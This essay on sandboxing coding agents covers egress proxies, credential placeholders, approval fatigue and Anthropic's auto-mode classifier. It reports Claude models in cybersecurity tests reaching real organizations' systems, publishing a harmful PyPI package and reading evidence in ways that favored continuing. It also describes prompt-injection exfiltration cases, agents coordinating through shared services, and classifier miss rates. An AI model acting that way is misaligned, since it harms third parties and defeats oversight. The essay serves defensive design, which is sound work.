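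Checking a hostname is a coarse control. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt TLS, the encryption that most web traffic uses, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also relies on the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to reach an unlisted host behind an approved name. Companies that need finer control can substitute a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. Programs in the sandbox then have to trust that proxy's certificate, and the proxy becomes a sensitive system because it can read everything they send.

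### A key that the sandbox never holds

A credential proxy adds passwords or keys to permitted requests from outside the sandbox. Suppose the missing package is private and the company's registry requires a token. The developer uses Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison described when it launched in February 2026. Adapted from Willison's example, the setup might look like this:

```python
with sdk.sandboxes.create(
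    allowNet=["packages.example.com", "docs.example.com"],
    secrets={
        "REGISTRY_TOKEN": {
            "hosts": ["packages.example.com"],
            "value": os.environ["REGISTRY_TOKEN"],
        }
    },
) as sandbox:
    ...  # the agent works here
```

This code runs outside the sandbox, where the real token is. Inside, the variable `REGISTRY_TOKEN` contains only a placeholder, a meaningless string that begins with `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER`. The package manager treats the placeholder as a normal token and includes it in its request. What happens next depends on the destination:

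- **The registry.** The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request, so the download succeeds.
- **The documentation site.** The sandbox may contact this site, but the token isn't for it. The proxy makes no substitution, and the site receives at most a useless string.
- **Any other site.** The network rules block the connection.

An injected instruction to print the token would reveal only the placeholder. However, the proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to find the placeholder, which has the drawbacks described above.

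Other developers have adopted the same pattern. Willison learned that Fly.io has a project called tokenizer that works this way, and the external sandboxes that Willison published in November 2026 offer credential replacement too. Prasakis built a credential proxy into SideKernel and compared the result with Docker Sandboxes. The three products differ in how much the user can control:

| | Deno Sandbox | Docker Sandboxes | SideKernel |
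|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Deno's servers | The developer's computer | The developer's Mac |
| Network rules | A list of permitted hosts | An allowlist that the user can edit while the sandbox runs | A switch that blocks everything except `api.anthropic.com` |
| Credentials it manages | Any key, tied to named hosts | The agent's login and the user's own keys | Claude's login |

SideKernel is the simplest to use and the least flexible. A developer who turns on its network switch can't make an exception for a package registry, and a private registry's token has to go into the sandbox. Claude's login stays on the host, but if a user first logs in from inside the sandbox, a copy stays there until SideKernel moves it to the Mac's keychain a moment later. Of the five products Prasakis tested, only Docker's showed which domains the sandbox had contacted. That record helps a developer write a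 short allowlist, because the developer doesn't know at the start which hosts a build will need.

A credential proxy prevents theft of a key but not its misuse. While the sandbox is running, the agent can do anything the registry allows the token's owner to do. If the token also allows uploads, an agent under an attacker's influence could publish a harmful package in the company's name without seeing the token. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends separating read and write permissions and limiting each credential to the operation that needs it. For the failing test, the developer should give the proxy a token that can only download.

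CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, illustrates the same gap with an agent for a gym. The agent's designers had limited which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can't enforce that second limit, because only the reservation system records who owns each reservation.

Placeholders don't work for secrets that never pass through the web proxy, such as the password for the running example's test database, which is on a private local network. A throwaway password for a database of invented records can safely stay in the sandbox. A key for signing commits isn't sent in any request, so the developer would do better to review the work and then sign it outside the sandbox. A proxy is also little help if real credentials are still in the sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherit its environment variables, including any credentials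 in them. Anthropic offers a setting that removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, but a token for a private registry may need separate treatment.

### An approved domain that accepted too much

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and filters network traffic through a proxy. It still had a serious leak, which an outside party reported to Anthropic. Cowork can't function without Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`. That address also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. A malicious file in the workspace could steer Claude into uploading the user's other files to someone else's account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on the allowlist.

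A separate kernel was already in place and made no difference. A credential proxy wouldn't have helped either, because nobody needed to steal the user's key.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts requests to its servers and accepts only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers'. But code that gained administrator rights there could presumably tamper with the proxy.

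Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers each entry a grant of every function that the domain offers. Developers can apply this idea to their own lists by asking what else each service does:

| Approved service | Why the agent needs it | What else it may allow | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | To run the model | Uploads to other customers' accounts | Accept only this sandbox's session token |
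| Code-hosting site | To download a project's history | Uploads to a stranger's project | Allow only downloads, from named projects |
| Package proxy | To download packages | Administration, and requests to other sites | Block every function except downloads |

The first of these risks applies to any sandbox that blocks network access but makes an exception for a model provider. SideKernel's switch leaves the same Anthropic address open, so it needs an equivalent check on whose key each request uses.

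An approved service can also extend the sandbox's reach through its own connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws this lesson from the package proxy in the Hugging Face incident. Like Lampson's rule, GitLab's advice would confine the service as well as the agent. GitLab recommends that companies let their package proxy contact only the registries it serves, secure it as carefully as a public website, and monitor its traffic. That traffic normally consists of short connections and small downloads with few errors, so a long connection or a large upload should stand out.

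These measures would protect the developer with the failing test better than a stronger kernel boundary would, but somebody has to maintain them. A team with one package proxy can do that reasonably well. An individual developer who needs a dozen services probably can't write narrow rules for all of them and is better off keeping sensitive files out of the sandbox.

### A harmful request from a deceived employee

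In Anthropic's other case, an internal exercise in February 2026, an ordinary-looking email asking for help tricked an employee into giving Claude the prompt it contained. Claude followed the prompt and sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

The result comes from one well-written prompt, repeated 25 times, so it doesn't show how often such tricks succeed in general. Training against prompt injection offers little help here because it teaches a model to distrust instructions in files and web pages, and these instructions came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

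Limiting file access would have stopped the agent from reading the credentials, and limiting network connections would have stopped it from sending them off the machine. A short-lived credential would at least have reduced the damage, and SC Media's commentator recommends giving agents credentials that expire.

The default settings in Claude Code's sandbox wouldn't reliably have stopped this attack, because they leave credential files readable. The network limit would have paused the upload to a new address, but Claude Code would then have prompted the deceived employee to approve it. To protect against this kind of deception, an organization has to block access to the credential files and refuse unlisted hosts through settings that employees can't loosen.

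The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff shared it in Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

### A network that everyone thought was closed

A filtering proxy does not help if traffic can bypass it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

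The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet reachable, so the models didn't need to break out of anything. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

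Anthropic later corrected both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident of similar severity. The evaluator METR agreed to conduct an independent investigation.

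In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. It now thinks that the models also interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and that they were reckless. To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

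The new explanation makes the network limit more important, since a developer can't count on a model to notice that a boundary is missing and stop. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A sentence in the prompt could not replace that isolation, and it may have encouraged the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

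This kind of mistake is fairly easy to detect. Before an agent starts work, a script in the sandbox can try to contact an unlisted address, both directly and through the proxy, and cancel the job if either attempt succeeds. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Network logs also have an advantage over monitors that read the model's reasoning, because they record a connection to an outside address whatever the model thinks about it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of that kind on the old transcripts, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

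### Separate sandboxes, shared services

Running each agent in its own sandbox keeps it from changing another agent's files or memory. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) questions how well this separates agents that share a service. The main example is the package service at OpenAI, which agents in separate sandboxes used to leave each other messages and divide up work.

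Green's larger worry is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. A worm made of text would need a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the message on. In a passage Willison quotes, Green argues that OpenAI's agents supplied both, and that email, Slack or shared documents could replace the package service. On this view, different people's personal agents could infect one another even if every sandbox worked perfectly.

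There is good evidence that agents can communicate in this way. Moody (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. They needed only write access to the same public website, not a shared private service. But open internet access doesn't always lead to cooperation. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, no instance of Claude tried to coordinate with another, though seven runs are too few to establish much.

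The evidence for a worm is weaker. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody has yet seen one outside a test. OpenAI's agents also shared a training and evaluation system, where advice from one was likely to be useful to another. A stranger's personal agent has less reason to follow such a message.

A worm grows only if each affected agent affects more than one other on average. If an agent's message reaches *n* others and a fraction *p* of them obey it and pass it on, that average is *n* × *p*. At the lowest success rate in the public prompt-injection competition, 0.5%, a message would need more than 200 readers, and at the highest, 8.5%, about 12. The real thresholds would probably be higher, because an agent also has to pass the message on. An email to three colleagues would usually fall short, but a package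 cache that serves thousands of sandboxes could exceed either threshold.

Services that many agents can write to therefore deserve the most attention. A company can make its package cache read-only for agents, give each agent its own place for notes, and treat anything one agent writes for another as untrusted input. Anthropic warns that agents in multi-agent systems may trust another agent's report more than a web page, even when the report repeats what the page said.

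Egress control still helps if an agent accepts a harmful instruction from another agent, because the agent can contact only the services on its own allowlist, with the permissions that its own credentials carry. Green's argument is strongest for personal agents, which need to read and send messages to be useful. A coding agent fixing a failing test usually doesn't need email, Slack or write access to anything that other agents read.

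## How much inconvenience developers will accept

A sandbox that blocks the package registry, hides the test database and asks for permission every minute gives developers a good reason to turn it off, and it then protects nothing. A sandbox that never interrupts anyone may permit too much. In the 2025 talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison argued that developers should always run Claude Code with its permission checks off, because it then becomes a different and far more useful product. The audience cheered this argument, but not Willison's second one, that developers should never turn the checks off.

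### Why approval prompts stop working

Claude Code originally relied on users to approve each risky step. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the approval prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were willing to refuse when a question seemed worth reading.

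Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from approval fatigue. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk.

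Many users also get rid of the prompts. In June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber considers this a deliberate shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the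 increase in interruptions.

Watching an agent works best for catching slow, visible problems, such as the agent rewriting the wrong part of a program. It does little to stop a command that uploads a password in a fraction of a second. Anthropic adds that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands, and that such supervision is unlikely to work well for people running several agents at once.

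### What 84% and 40% measure

Sandboxes reduce permission prompts because commands that stay within fixed limits don't need approval. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts, and Haugland reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often.

A single sandbox could produce both Anthropic's 84% reduction and Cursor's 40% reduction, because the companies didn't count the same thing. Anthropic counted permission prompts among its own staff. Cursor counted stops without defining them, and an agent can also stop because it has finished, has a question or has run into an error. Suppose that in a long session without a sandbox, an agent would ask for permission 200 times and stop another 220 times for those other reasons. A sandbox that removed 168 of the permission prompts would cut prompts by 84% and total stops by 40%.

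Cursor's users may also have had fewer prompts to remove, because they could already let listed commands run without approval, while Claude Code asked before most commands by default.

Neither figure shows which prompts disappeared. At a 93% approval rate, the user would refuse 14 of the 200 requests. If all 14 are among the 32 that remain, the user would refuse nearly half of the remaining prompts, which ought to keep their attention. If the sandbox removes prompts evenly, only about two of the 14 remain, and the other 12 commands run without the user's approval. The sandbox would still limit those commands, but they could damage the project itself.

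Fewer prompts should at least mean better decisions about the ones that are left. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about one dangerous command in 20 after the fiftieth prompt. Three quarters of the prompts in a 200-prompt session come after that point, but none do in a 32-prompt session.

### Who uses a sandbox, and why others don't

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. The 35 could give more than one reason:

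| Reason for never using a sandbox | People | Share of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60% |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 | 31% |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 | 26% |
| Built-in sandbox is sufficient | 7 | 20% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11% |

Most of the non-users had never thought about using a sandbox, so inconvenience explains little of why they don't use one. A sandbox that is on by default would probably protect more of them than one that is easier to set up.

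Effort mattered more to people who had tried a sandbox. Six of the seven who stopped using one said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight had to recreate their settings, tools and logins, and seven found it hard or slow to share files between the sandbox and the host. Five had difficulty installing the sandbox, and five had difficulty managing several sandboxes. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer, although engineers argue at length about startup times. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

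Respondents said in their own words that they wanted sandboxes to be nearly invisible. They also wanted to save a working setup as a template, write finer-grained rules and see what the agent had done.

Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal. Respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and a Georgia Tech course forum and Slack channels. A third worked in security, so Prasakis thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Prasakis also wrote most of the answer options, which may have influenced what people chose.

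The count also depends on how respondents understood the word "sandbox". Seven people who said they had never used one also said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. If all seven had it turned on, actual use was 33 of 68, or 49%. But 87% of the agent users in the survey ran Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have been relying on protection they had never turned on.

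### Twenty-three tests of convenience

Prasakis turned the three most common complaints into 23 tests and ran them on five products that put an agent in a microVM on a Mac. A product passed a test if it had a documented feature for the task, however awkward that feature was to use.

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
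| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel's score needs the most caution because Prasakis built SideKernel and based both its features and the tests on the same survey. To limit the bias, Prasakis set the pass conditions in advance and recorded ease of use in separate notes. Those precautions make the results easier to check, but they don't remove the advantage SideKernel gets from tests chosen by its own designer.

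The tie also hides a security difference. Pasting an image into a Claude session counts as much in the score as allowing one website while blocking the rest. SideKernel passed only the first of these two tests, and Docker Sandboxes passed only the second.

A developer who wants to give a running Docker sandbox a file from elsewhere on the Mac has to open another terminal, remember the sandbox's name, work out the destination path and type a command. In SideKernel, the developer drags the file into the Claude session and approves the transfer. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM require the developer to list network ports before the sandbox starts, when it may not yet be clear which ports the project needs.

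All five products failed one test. When a developer edits a shared file on the Mac, programs in the sandbox receive no notification. A web server that reloads the application after each edit would presumably keep serving the old version.

### Agents that kept retrying

A sandbox can waste the agent's time as well as the developer's. If the network rules block a package installation, a developer who turned on the sandbox will soon suspect that it is the cause. Cursor's agents, however, kept rerunning blocked commands until the harness's output included which limit had stopped the command and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for more access.

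Writing those explanations took a lot of manual testing, according to Haugland. Engineers ran a few common tasks, looked for unexpected behavior from the agent, adjusted the text and ran the tasks again. Cursor reports that benchmark performance improved significantly once the error messages named the limit, but doesn't say by how much.

This remedy will produce more prompts, because the agent will ask for access more readily. It would help if the agent planned around the sandbox's limits from the start. Haugland hopes for models trained inside sandboxes, which could predict what a command can do before running it.

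### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode deals with approval fatigue by replacing the person who approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 for developers who want to start a long task and walk away, which they can't do if every command needs a click. Anthropic describes how Claude Code handles each proposed action:

1. **Safe tools.** Reading and searching files need no review. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.
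2. **Edits in the project.** These also go ahead without review, because the developer can inspect them later in the project's history.
3. **Everything else.** A separate model, the classifier, makes a quick decision to allow or block. If it would block, it considers the action again with more reasoning.
4. **Refusals.** Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to the user.

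The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Claude therefore can't persuade it to approve a command, and injected text in a file doesn't reach it directly. Another program scans what Claude reads and adds a warning when something looks like an injected instruction.

Anthropic aims the classifier mainly at overeager behavior. In one incident, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a project, and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that deletion because the user might have meant only the local copies.

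In its first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. At that rate, a session with 200 ordinary actions would average less than one false alarm, and Claude can usually recover from one without interrupting the user. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

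Anthropic published newer results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans:

| Evidence | With auto mode | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Blocked 89% | Human testers refused 13.6% |
| Real sessions already flagged for review | Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% | 6.3% with manual approval |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research | Missed 7% after improvements | Missed 12% before |
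| 720 prompt-injection attempts by Trajectory Labs, a testing company | None succeeded | 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks |

The experiment with the testers is a strong argument against manual approval. Of the 1,053 commands, auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Adding manual approval to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, so it adds almost nothing once reviewers stop reading the commands.

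The other results are harder to interpret. An AI model graded the harm in the real sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't. In the prompt-injection test, Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so their training accounts for most of the resistance. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, so attackers who adapt to the current one could do better.

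Auto mode has spread quickly since then. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in it by default in the terminal and in VS Code. Anthropic began extending it to most other Claude apps in late October.

### Where a classifier can do more than a sandbox

Anthropic's case for auto mode is strongest where a sandbox is unavailable or would block the task. Claude Code has no sandbox in an ordinary Windows session, and some tasks, such as managing a company's servers, need access that a sandbox would remove. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because the user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

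A classifier can also assess whether a permitted action makes sense. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. A sandbox that allowed access to that cluster would have let them through, because it restricts actions by what the agent may reach, not by what the user wanted.

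OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer agent, called Auto-review, that considers only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times, compared with the 720 stops that manual approval would have required.

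That example shows how much the sandbox handles before any model has to make a judgment, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. In Trajectory Labs' tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

The sandbox's rules are also compromises between security and convenience. OpenAI lets commands read most of the disk for convenience, according to *Inside the Codex sandbox*, but blocks the network despite the inconvenience. *Running Codex safely* describes the settings OpenAI uses for its own staff. Employees can't switch the sandbox off, but they have less reason to want to because common development folders are added to it in advance and requests for exceptions go to the reviewer.

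### Why Willison still wants enforced limits

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objected on the day auto mode launched that a protection based on an AI model can produce different results for the same input. Willison wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts file access and network connections. The default rules for auto mode's classifier also allowed Claude to install packages that the project already listed. An attacker can take over such a package and make it harmful, as had happened to a popular one that morning.

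The August results changed part of this view. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But auto mode had still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Willison also didn't see how any classifier could reliably catch a harmful package whose instructions look like routine setup.

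Later that month, Willison described an attack on auto mode by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for work on prompt injection. Rehberger reported that Claude Code ran an attacker's program in about 80% of attempts. In a few attempts, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The attack misled Claude about what a piece of code would do and didn't depend on Claude obeying hidden instructions, so it doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it does show how narrow that result is. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating system sandbox, restricting its network access and keeping credentials out of it.

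An outside test from spring 2026 supports the same conclusion. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios about operating software systems. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. The test predates Anthropic's improvements and deliberately used ambiguous cases, so 81% is not an estimate of ordinary performance. But the gap in checking project edits follows from auto mode's design, which still leaves those edits for the developer to review.

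Even a small miss rate matters if an agent under an attacker's influence keeps trying. At the 7% miss rate from Apollo's attacks, an agent making three independent attempts would have about a 20% chance of getting at least one past the classifier before the three-refusal limit stopped the session. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one is likely to block a similar one, but an attacker can vary them. A network rule that blocks unlisted addresses works regardless of how often the agent tries or how persuasively it justifies the request.

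Willison is right about unattended agents that read text from strangers, and Anthropic is right that manual approval is a poor substitute for either auto mode's classifier or the sandbox. Users can turn on both. The sandbox limits the damage from a command that the classifier misjudged, and the classifier can stop a destructive command that the sandbox would permit. Claude Code provides only the classifier by default, so developers who want both have to turn on the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
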